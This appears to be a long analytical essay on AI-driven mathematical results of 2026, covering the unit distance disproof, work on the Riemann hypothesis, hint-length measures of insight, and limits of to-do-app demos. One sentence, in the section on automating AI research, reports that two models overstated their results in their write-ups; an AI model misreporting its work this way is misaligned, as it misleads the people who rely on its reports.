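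He saw that a finer grid gives more pairs. If the dots are a fifth of an inch apart, a dot is an inch from any dot five steps away along its row or column. It is also an inch from any dot three steps away in one direction and four at right angles to it, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each dot away from the edges then has 12 partners instead of four, which raises the number of pairs on a 16 × 16 grid from 480 to 976. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* also includes a spacing of 1/√65 of an inch. Each dot then has up to 16 partners, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², but the total drops to 912 because more of the partners fall outside the grid.

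By choosing the spacing carefully, Erdős could get about

$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The quantity $\log\log n$ grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts believed him. Proving it was another matter. The best upper limit anyone had proved was about $n^{4/3}$, from 1984.

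OpenAI's model showed that for infinitely many values of $n$ some arrangement has at least

$$n^{1+\delta}$$

pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The original proof gave no value for $\delta$, and the first simplified version gave a ludicrously small one, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, sharpened every step and got 0.014. By July the record was about 0.0358, according to the mathematician Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026). The true value could be anything from there up to 1/3.

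### Fixed primes and a growing number system

Both constructions depend on factorizing numbers. A grid point $a$ steps across and $b$ steps up corresponds to the number $a + bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. In this number system, called the Gaussian integers, some ordinary primes split into two factors:

$$5 = (2+i)(2-i), \qquad 13 = (3+2i)(3-2i)$$

Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the center. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are two choices of factor for each prime, so there are four products, and rotating each by quarter turns gives the 16 partners.

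Including 17 as a third prime would double the partners to 32. But it would also make the circle √17 times as wide, so the grid would need about 17 times as many dots to hold it. The next primes that split are 29 and 37. Erdős kept one number system and used more and more primes, and his advantage fades because each doubling requires more dots than the last.

The model did it the other way round: it fixed the primes and let the number system grow. Among the Gaussian integers, 101 splits into 10 + i and 10 − i, which gives one choice. In a larger number system of the right kind these factors split further, so that the same prime might provide ten choices, or a thousand. The price of a doubling then stops rising. If every doubling multiplies the number of dots by some fixed factor $M$, each dot has about

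$$n^{\log 2/\log M}$$

partners, which is a fixed power of $n$, as the result requires.

For Sawin's 0.014, $M$ is about 3 × 10²¹, far larger than 17 or 29, and the old grid gives more pairs for any number of dots that anybody could draw. Going by the formulas alone, with the best constant the grid allows, the new arrangement overtakes it only when $n$ has around 10²¹ digits, or around 100 million digits with the July record. Understanding AI drew a small pattern built in a similar way, with 1,345 dots and 5,916 pairs, whereas a square grid of 1,296 dots has 7,632. Erdős's conjecture is still false, because it was about what happens when $n$ is large enough.

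The first obstacle was that factorization partly breaks down in large number systems, so many combinations of factors no longer correspond to any actual number. If this loss grows faster than the number of combinations, no usable combinations remain. Golod and Shafarevich had already provided a method for building an endless tower of ever larger number systems in which the loss stays manageable. The second obstacle was making chosen primes keep splitting completely at every level of the tower, which Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already shown how to do.

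The other obstacle is that these numbers form a grid in a space of many dimensions, not in a plane. The model's proof takes a bounded piece of that grid and projects it onto a plane, like a shadow. The proof uses steps that have length 1 in every coordinate, so they still have length 1 after the projection. No two points land on the same spot.

### Four things a discoverer needed

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, gives four conditions in his part of the paper by Alon and colleagues. A good mathematician would have had to:

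1. spend significant time on the problem in the first place;
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős kept saying he believed it;
3. think that other number systems were promising enough to deserve a lot of work;
4. know enough class field theory, the part of number theory that the towers come from, to see that existing results could finish the job.

Bloom's co-authors show how rarely these go together. Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar knew the number theory but had never heard of the problem. Litt knew the problem's statement but little else about it. Gowers had thought about the problem a bit, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it, and he says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory.

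Jacob Tsimerman came much closer. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using a varying family of number systems, but kept their degree, a measure of their size, within a fixed limit. He also thought of letting the degree grow, which he calls "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out, partly because it involves so many decisions at once, such as how big the primes should be, how large a piece of the grid to take and how much splitting to require.

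Sawin explains why even a determined person might have given up. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed number system and take larger and larger pieces of it. But in any fixed system the suitable prime factors thin out at the same rate, so each doubling becomes harder to get, as before, and the final count matches Erdős's. Someone who tried five systems would get the same answer each time and reasonably conclude that the choice of system doesn't matter. It matters only when the systems themselves keep growing, which trying more fixed ones wouldn't reveal.

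The leap could also have been made in two smaller steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos found a construction in which the primes and the number system both grow, which gives about $n^{1 + c/\log\log\log n}$ pairs. That is more than Erdős's construction gives but fewer than OpenAI's, and it needs much less number theory because the number systems come from adding square roots of ordinary primes. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, Tao says one can easily imagine a history in which somebody found this version first, as a fairly natural change to Erdős's, and somebody else then brought in the towers.

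Wood goes further and believes that the experts behind the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they did reading the model's proof. But before the proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group to work on this problem. Her claim is plausible but can't be tested now, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is complete.

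### How long a hint?

Gowers tries to measure the size of the leap by treating the difficulty of a proof as the length of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. He calls this measure, which came out of discussions in his Cambridge group, "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". (The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.) Hint length is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

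An obvious objection is that an expert never strictly needs a hint. There are only $2^k$ possible hints of $k$ bits, so the expert could try them all. Gowers therefore adjusts the measure to something like

$$2^k + t$$

where $t$ is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof once the hint is there. A proof can be hard because the hint is long, because the remaining work is long, or both.

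Gowers then imagines a shared book of hints in which common advice has a short code, and goes through the hints for this proof. The first is to look for a counterexample. This seems to be one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers thinks it should count for more because it would have surprised most experts. Under the standard measure of information, an expert who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false would learn $\log_2(1/0.05)$, or about 4.3 bits, from the hint.

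OpenAI didn't give its model this hint. *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the company's write-up of the proof, reproduces the prompt, which another AI had written. The prompt asked for a complete proof or a complete disproof, explained what each would require, and didn't favor either.

The second hint is to generalize the best known construction. Mathematicians do this all the time, so the hint's code would be very short, and Gowers thinks it leads fairly quickly from the Gaussian integers to larger number systems. He had to ask Sawin for the third hint, which is to let the degree of the number systems increase while keeping the primes bounded. Sawin expected this hint to help an expert a great deal, but probably not enough to make the rest an exercise.

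The total seems fairly short to Gowers, even with an allowance for surprise, because much of the remaining argument was in the literature and "look it up" is a short hint. He compares this with the proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz that nearly settled Erdős's related question about how many different distances $n$ dots must have. That proof used surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem, so he guesses that its hint would be quite a bit longer. He says he is "speculating wildly". Nobody has written the hint book, and he relies on someone else for the hardest part of the estimate.

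One small piece of experimental evidence suggests that a publicly available model was already close to solving the 80-year-old problem. According to Understanding AI, Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found soon after the announcement that GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint.

### What search can buy

The term $2^k$ puts a price on insight. Take an invented proof that needs 20 bits of hints, and suppose that a searcher with no insight at all can test one possible hint per minute. There are 1,048,576 of them, so one searcher needs about two years. A thousand searchers working in parallel need about 17 and a half hours. Longer hints look like this:

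| Hint | Possible hints | One searcher | A thousand searchers | A million searchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about a million | 2 years | 17 hours | 1 minute |
| 30 bits | about a billion | 2,000 years | 2 years | 18 hours |
| 40 bits | about a trillion | 2 million years | 2,000 years | 2 years |

A thousand times as much computing therefore makes up for only about ten bits of missing insight. Conversely, a mathematician whose sense of where to search is worth ten bits can keep up with a thousand searchers without it, and a model that acquired that sense would benefit as much as if it had a thousand times the hardware.

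The minute allowed in this example isn't long enough to tell whether an approach to a research problem works. If it took a day, a thousand searchers would need almost three years to find the 20-bit proof. Testing an approach can require Tsimerman's scary calculations. A model that does them quickly and keeps going has a smaller $t$, so it can try more hints.

The example also assumes that the searcher gets no feedback until the whole hint is right. If the 20 bits instead came as four hints of five bits each, and the searcher could tell when each one was correct, there would be at most 32 options at each stage and 128 in all, which one person could test in a couple of hours. Most mathematical research is possible only because of some feedback of this kind. Sawin's point about fixed number systems is that the unit distance problem lacked this feedback at a crucial stage. A person who had the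 first two hints right would have seen no improvement over Erdős, and would have had little reason to go on to the third.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes a set-up that openly relies on search. Separate copies of Mythos work on the problem without seeing each other's work, then one copy summarizes the promising paths and passes them to a new group of copies. By then everyone running the experiment knew that the conjecture was false, which told them at least as much as the first hint, whether or not they passed it on.

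### Half the time, at full effort

OpenAI's model had no such system around it. According to OpenAI, it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specially for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. People read its answer only after a separate AI system had graded it as very probably correct.

After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of computing. According to Understanding AI's reading of the published chart, the internal model succeeded about half the time at the largest token budget. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one solution 99.9% of the time. OpenAI could have run the model several times before the first success, but it wouldn't have needed thousands of runs and a checker to discard the failures. Most of whatever searching took place must have happened within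 single chains of thought.

That allows a very rough estimate. Scientific American reports that the model produced hundreds of pages. At a few ideas per page, that is perhaps a thousand ideas, or about $2^{10}$. If the proof had needed 20 bits of hints and the model had picked ideas blindly, it would have succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, not once in two. So either the model needed only about ten bits of hints because it knows so much number theory, or it chose what to try much better than blindly. We can't determine which from the success rate, and the estimate leaves out any searching inside the network that the model didn't write down.

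The full chain of thought might be more informative, but OpenAI published only a rewritten summary. *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* begins with a long run of failures. The model considers making several copies of a good arrangement, but this only weakens the result. It adds up unit steps in many directions to get the corners of a high-dimensional cube, which gives about $n \log n$ pairs, fewer than Erdős's grid. It also tries roots of unity, powers of a single point on the circle, and patterns borrowed from finite number systems. It usually finds the flaw within a paragraph. Then it notices that the best arrangements might involve number systems of enormous degree, and considers whether this could help rather than be a nuisance.

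Shankar was struck that most of the text is about building a counterexample rather than proving the conjecture. He also noticed that the model went through ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, then worked towards the proof quite methodically. To him this suggests a mix of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a liking for constructions. The text does read that way, but no outside expert has seen the original, and the rewriting may have made the turning point look cleaner than it was.

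### Ingenious or just patient

Shankar gives the model the most credit. He concludes that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas" and of carrying them out, and calls the proof very human but extremely ingenious. The Mathematical Association of America's article *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* attributes the success to assuming that Erdős was wrong and then working hard with known approaches. It adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

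Bloom was very surprised by the news, then a little less so when he heard that it was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalized Erdős's own construction. He asks whether the proof taught people anything new about the problem, and answers "a moderated yes". The counterexample showed that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but it didn't provide the powerful new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

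When Gowers first heard about the result, on a video call with Bubeck, he misunderstood and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. A proof would have seemed to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. He stressed that he wasn't saying this had happened, and he later developed the distinction into his August argument about search and "nose". He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation.

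These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Shankar is judging the idea, Bloom what people learned from it, and Gowers what sort of ability it takes to find it. The step to fixed primes and growing number systems was a leap. Nobody had written it down for this problem, and it can't have been routine if Tsimerman thought of growing the degree and backed away. But it combined existing ideas rather than introducing a new concept. As Alon and colleagues explain, Lenstra had used the same kind of towers to construct codes, and others had used them to pack spheres. Those problems are naturally high-dimensional, so a high-dimensional grid is an obvious thing to try. Using one for dots on a flat sheet was new. Bubeck, who had every reason to praise the model, told Scientific American that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

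The model also didn't find the easiest version of its idea. It used many primes where Sawin later needed one, and a more awkward kind of tower than the one Victor Wang suggested. Its paper left out closely related earlier work. Wood points out that readers would assume a person who left out that work had never seen it, but a model has in some sense seen all of it.

Litt writes that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI mathematics had so far come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some of the problems. OpenAI found this proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and did not report in its announcement how many the model failed to solve. Searching across problems favors those with short hints, just as searching within a problem does, so one success doesn't show how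 often the model could make such a leap on a problem that somebody needs solved.

Litt thought the model "got lucky" in finding a famous problem where the experts had missed something within reach. He also guessed that such problems were less rare than people believed, and OpenAI's release of 377 more results in October suggests he was right.

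## How far the discoveries of 2026 go beyond known ideas

The unit distance proof of May 2026 combined existing ideas and introduced no new concept. Over the next six months, AI systems settled several much harder problems, but where experts have had time to work out what was new, they have mostly found recombinations of existing ideas, some of them startling. They are still analyzing the solution to the Riemann hypothesis.

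### A by-product of 650 failures

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Its zeros, the inputs where it equals zero, determine how the primes are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero that matters for the primes has real part 1/2. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of these zeros. That month, Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%.

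Nobody had asked Claude for that result. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had told it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again and then mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". This time Claude launched about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each work on part of the job. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

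According to a record of the session, also from Anthropic, the copy in charge did almost no mathematics itself. It gave each subagent a target, some earlier reports to read and usually its own forecast of the outcome. It also required a control case, a function similar to zeta for which the hypothesis is false. An argument that works just as well for that function must contain a mistake, so the control case is an easy way to get some feedback on a problem that offers very little.

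The idea that finally worked joined two lines of research. One was a series of recent papers that let mathematicians use techniques from 1973 without first assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and the other was a paper by Enrico Bombieri from 2000. The method gets a count out of two sums. Suppose that some numbers, positive and negative, add up to 10, and that their squares add up to 20. At least five of them must be positive, because four positive numbers that add up to 10 or more have squares adding up to at least 25. In general, if the numbers add up to $T > 0$ and their squares to $Q$, then

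$$\text{number of positives} \ge \frac{T^2}{Q}$$

In Claude's argument, zeros on the line produce positive quantities and zeros off it produce negative ones. A more elaborate inequality limits how many zeros can be off the line. The argument doesn't require knowing where the zeros are, because a classical formula turns sums over zeros into sums over primes.

Anthropic says the decisive step was the "courage" to treat the positive and negative parts together. This step recombines existing ideas. The 650 failures are little evidence of how large a step it was, since they were attempts at a different problem, but they do show how useful it is to be able to continue after repeated failure.

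Three weeks later, Lamzouri (2026) gave a simpler proof in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*. He wrote that the main mechanism of Claude's argument was "not immediately transparent", and replaced its matrices with a single inequality to which a known theorem applies directly. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites an October preprint that raised the bound again, to 67.35%. That gain of about 0.1 percentage points, after a jump of more than 25, suggests that the idea may not yield much more.

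The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis itself. Even a proof for 100% of the zeros wouldn't be enough, because exceptions can be so rare that they make up 0% of the total and still exist. Perfect squares, for example, make up 0% of whole numbers in this sense, although there are infinitely many of them.

### Harder problems, familiar ideas

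In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. OpenAI's model proved that a smooth flow can develop one if a suitable outside force acts on the fluid.

The proof built on the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Roughly, they stack infinitely many layers of swirling fluid, each much smaller than the last, so that the larger layers stretch the smaller ones and make them spin faster. The outside force makes this easier because any mismatch between the designed flow and the equations can go into the force, as long as the force stays smooth. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, with a colleague, had already used such methods on fluids with much weaker friction than real ones. The remaining work was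 very hard, but it seems to have been a matter of carrying out a known plan. By 20 November there was also an AI-assisted argument for the version without a force. Terence Tao classed it as readable but incomplete in a post that Torres summarises.

OpenAI's release of 377 results on 6 October included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Both limit the error in the standard formula for estimating how many primes there are below a given number. There are 2,220,819,602,560,918,840 primes below $10^{20}$, and the formula is off by about 223 million, so it gets about the first ten digits right. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, roughly the first half of the digits will be right, however large the number. The weaker version guarantees only some fixed fraction of them, perhaps a small one, but before October nobody had proved this for any fraction.

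In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The proof needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he and Radziwiłł had developed.

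Anyone who considers recombining known ideas a minor skill has to explain how it settled such a major question. But the result also shows that a problem's difficulty is a weaker guide to the novelty of its solution than it seemed, so the fact that a model solved a famous problem doesn't show that it invented something.

The models can also do more than repeat the literature. Quanta Magazine reports that AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. A system that only retrieved the accepted answer would have repeated the mistake, as people did for 30 years.

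The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is harder to classify. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each variable must be true or false and each condition involves three variables. Fifty variables allow $2^{50}$ combinations, about a thousand trillion. Clever algorithms avoid trying them all, but every known algorithm still took a time that grew by some fixed factor with each extra variable, and the hypothesis said that this was unavoidable. On 26 October, OpenAI released an algorithm by one of its models that takes time

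$$2^{o(n)}$$

which means that the average factor per variable sinks towards 1 as the number of variables, $n$, grows. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of its own algorithm on 16 October, with no human input.

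Two companies' models found the idea within weeks of each other, so anyone who took seriously the possibility that the hypothesis was false could probably have found it with a thorough search. As with the unit distance conjecture, most experts believed the hypothesis and had little reason to look for a disproof. The quick simplifications suggest that the core idea is compact, but not that it was already known.

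### A chain a thousand links long

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the November proof into one hard estimate and two fairly standard steps. The estimate concerns running totals over the primes, adjusted so that the expected growth cancels out. Certain combinations of these totals stay below

$$x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$$

for every $x$ in a stretch from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$. Here $\varepsilon$ can be as small as you like, and there are such stretches however far out you go.

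A zero off the line would break this ceiling. For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would add to the total a wave whose height grows like $x^{0.6}$. At $x = 10^{20}$ that is about $10^{12}$, while the ceiling is only a little above $10^{10}$, and the gap keeps widening. So no zero can have a real part above 1/2. Zeros also come in mirror pairs on either side of the line, so one at 0.4 would imply another at 0.6. Therefore no zero can have a real part below 1/2 either.

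If the proof contains a new concept, it is presumably in the estimate. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who guided Claude, calling the estimate a descendant of an argument by Stepanov. Stepanov was working on an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis that comes down to counting the solutions of certain equations. He built a polynomial that is zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 100, it has at most 100 zeros, so there are at most 100 solutions. But if it is zero ten times over at each solution, as $(x-3)^{10}$ is at 3, there are at most ten. This repetition, called multiplicity, makes the bound strong enough to be useful.

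Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge says he guided the work to a setting where a substitute might exist, and that Claude then began to awe him. His main example is a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries, and each lift in the chain imitates one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, so a sum over the numbers up to a million would use a thousand lifts.

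Theta lifts are decades old, but using a chain of them that grows with the problem may be new. The unit distance proof is similar, in that the model let the number system grow instead of keeping it fixed. One could call this recombination on a very large scale, or a new concept if number theorists come to use the principle that "a long enough chain of lifts behaves like multiplicity" elsewhere. It will take them a while to find out whether it is useful in other problems.

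### From 17 million lines to one estimate

On 20 November Alpöge released only the Lean code and a brief announcement. Experts could understand little of his outline. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes one who wrote that it "reads like it was written by an insane person". The code was no easier to read, as only one of its more than 175,000 files contained any comments, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

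Volunteers who set out to map and shrink the code found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of it. The rest built the tools for that argument, including much established theory that nobody had yet put into Lean's library. Deleting everything the main theorems didn't use would have cut the code by only about 8%, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite of the proof. One edition has about 300,000 lines and plenty of explanation, and a compact one has about 76,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checking programs accepted the compact edition. The proof had shrunk by a factor of about 230 in five days, so its original length is a very poor measure of the size of its ideas.

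Alpöge more or less agrees. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that he deliberately let the proof run long because he finds big numbers hilarious, and that he bet most of it was unnecessary. His figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was also a joke, and the real figure was 60,000. Jay used the joke figure to estimate that the compact edition would fill nearly 1,300 pages, but the same calculation with 60,000 gives about 310.

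Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. He deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 statements in classical language, none of which he proves outright. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that also leaves one arithmetic estimate unproved. The Lean proof covers all of this, so the theorem has no gap. People can now read how the estimate implies the hypothesis, but they don't yet have a readable explanation of why the estimate is true.

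### The 940-page manuscript

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a manuscript on the same problem by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for 12 years without AI. Reporters treated this as a contest between people and machines. Masullo's former adviser, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript for months, and the two had planned to spend another year on it before making it public.

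APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) explains Masullo's plan. André Weil found a formula with the primes on one side and the zeros on the other. In 1998 Alain Connes recast it in geometric form, but could do so only for finitely many primes at a time. Masullo tries to extend Connes's version to all the primes. He measures the size of functions so coarsely that only zeros within a narrow strip around the line show up in the formula. He shrinks the strip until only the line is left, concludes that there are no zeros elsewhere, and calls the hypothesis "a topological phenomenon".

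Keeping a zero from showing up in one formula doesn't by itself prove that the zero doesn't exist, so much depends on how he compares the two sides. About eight hours after posting the manuscript, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself says it is far from ready. For now, the manuscript isn't a second proof, but its central idea is closer to what people usually mean by a new concept than anything yet identified in the proof that works.

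### What an unreadable proof is good for

De Toffoli and Duede's objection to the Lean proof is partly about trust. A readable proof lets people check a theorem themselves, but if nobody can follow the proof, everyone has to rely on a program to check it.

Checking the proof in Lean addresses this part of the complaint fairly well. An ordinary machine with 12 cores can rebuild the compact proof in an hour or two, and Rubinstein has published the scripts for his checks. Anyone who runs them has to trust software, but several programs written by different people give the same result. Most readers of a long human proof rely on its referees, who had no such software to help them.

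The complaint about understanding is stronger. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its discoverer didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), asks in *Initial Thoughts on RH* whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash instead. In his view, a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, and this is no longer true. He compares Alpöge to someone who found a book with a proof in it and took it off the shelf, though he later agreed that this gives Alpöge too little credit. He writes that "the work on RH can begin" now that everyone can try to read the book.

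A reader of his post replied that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups either, yet mathematicians accept this enormous theorem. The comparison is limited because many people wrote that proof, and each part made sense to somebody.

Ananyo Bhattacharya, writing in the *Spectator*, doubts that people will bother to extract the ideas from machine proofs, because the prestige goes to whoever is first and there is little reason to look for a more illuminating proof once a machine has found one. So far the famous results don't support his view. Lamzouri took three weeks to find a clearer proof about the zeta zeros, and Holtz's paper came 12 days after the Riemann announcement. But these theorems are among the most famous in mathematics, and it is much less clear who will do the same for the lesser-known of OpenAI's 377 results.

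How far the discoveries of 2026 go beyond known ideas depends partly on what mathematicians reward. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations", comparable to the credit people used to get for proving something first. McBurnett reports that Tao also wants less emphasis on being first and more on finding a theorem's "right proof".

Looking for the ideas in a proof also requires care. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which shows that the Lean proof OpenAI released with its Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. Anyone who studied the written proof to find the idea the computer had checked would have been studying a different argument. The Riemann proof had no written version, so this problem couldn't arise there.

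### Inventing a method when there is no proof checker

AI research is a natural place to look for leaps outside mathematics because its experiments produce scores. But the experiments cost money, and a trick that works in a small test may fail in a large one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment in which two models had to come up with a training method as good as a recent human invention they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

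Two newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still did not fully solve the task. So although the original gap looks like a missing leap, some of it may come from difficulty in making a method work rather than in thinking of it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but one would expect the opposite outcome if implementation were the only obstacle.

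Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) provides evidence to the contrary. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. The efficiency of models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, models would have matched the best experts less than four months earlier.

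These results are compatible. Reinforcement learning can quite directly train a model to choose the next experiment when the goal is fixed and each result tells it something. This skill is also a form of what Gowers calls "nose", and TasteVal is some evidence that models now have it where feedback is good. Epoch's task needed an idea for a whole method, and partial attempts may have given little sign of whether the model was getting closer. The tests also used different models, so some of the difference in results may just reflect progress in the models. It would be very useful to run Epoch's test on Opus 5.5 with a method invented after the model's training ended.

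### Cap sets and 1911

In mathematics, Gowers's test for nose is a proof as surprising as the 2016 cap-set solution. The card game *Set* is a small case of the cap-set problem. Each of its 81 cards has four features with three possible values each, and players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in every feature. You can lay out 20 cards with no such trio, but never 21. With $n$ features there are $3^n$ cards, and before 2016 the best known upper limit for large $n$ was $3^n$ divided by slightly more than $n$. The new limit was about

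$$2.756^n$$

For a thousand features, that is lower by a factor of about $10^{33}$. The proof was only a few pages long. Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach had used polynomials in an unexpected way on a related problem, and within weeks Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had independently adapted their method to cap sets.

The quasi-Riemann proof also surprised experts, though it used old ideas. The ideas behind the Riemann proof may turn out to be as reusable as the cap-set method. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline starts with a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the finished result on 16 November. Within six weeks, an idea from one company's AI had helped another company's model prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge calls one of the two ideas he started from "new and shocking". He is hardly neutral, but nobody else was yet in a position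 to judge.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more dramatic test, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The cutoff would remove the usual doubt about whether the answer was in the training data.

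No one seems to have publicly attempted this with a model anywhere near the size of the leading ones. Researchers in Zurich have trained Ranke-4B, a model with four billion weights, on text from before 1913, but they built it for studying history. A serious obstacle is that far less text survives from before 1911 than a leading model now trains on, so a failure might show only that the model had too little training text to be good at physics.

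A success would be astonishing, but people could still argue about what kind of leap it was. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and Ricci and Levi-Civita had worked out the mathematics of curved spaces, so joining the two might count as recombination. A model asked for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity would also have been given a good part of Einstein's question. Critics made the same objection to BACON, the program that rediscovered Kepler's law.

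A more modest version would be easier to run. Researchers could train a model on text up to the end of 2015 and ask it for the best upper bound it can prove on the size of cap sets. It would have far more training text than a model limited to text up to 1911. Lean could check its proof, and mathematicians who were surprised by the 2016 result could judge whether the proof used the same method.

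## Why a to-do app says little about complex software

Far more people have watched a model write software than will ever ask one for a bound on cap sets, and a to-do app is a favorite request. The user types a sentence or two, and some minutes later the model produces a page for adding tasks, ticking them off and deleting them. People who couldn't have written it themselves are understandably impressed, but few useful programs are easier to write, and few are likely to be more common in the code that models learn from.

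### One kind of data, four operations

A to-do app stores only tasks, each a line of text with a mark for whether it is done. The program has to create, display, change and delete them. Work on the app starts from an empty folder, so there is no existing code to break, and only one person uses the list.

Programmers wrote to-do apps as samples long before LLMs did. Web developers choose among many frameworks, or ready-made foundations for a site's interface, and TasteJS's *TodoMVC* lets them compare the same small app in most of the popular ones. It has been the standard teaching example for over a decade, and an old copy already lists more than twenty frameworks. Every version follows one public specification, so a model's training data probably included both the specification and dozens of apps that meet it. The project now also supplies a prompt to paste into AI coding agents. It warns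 that a to-do app gives only a limited view of what a framework can do, and the app gives a similarly limited view of what a model can do.

A to-do app also works well as a demonstration. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) points out that a program with a visible interface can be easy for users to judge but slow for a person to build. People can see within seconds that the buttons work, but not how the program stores the tasks or what it does when something goes wrong.

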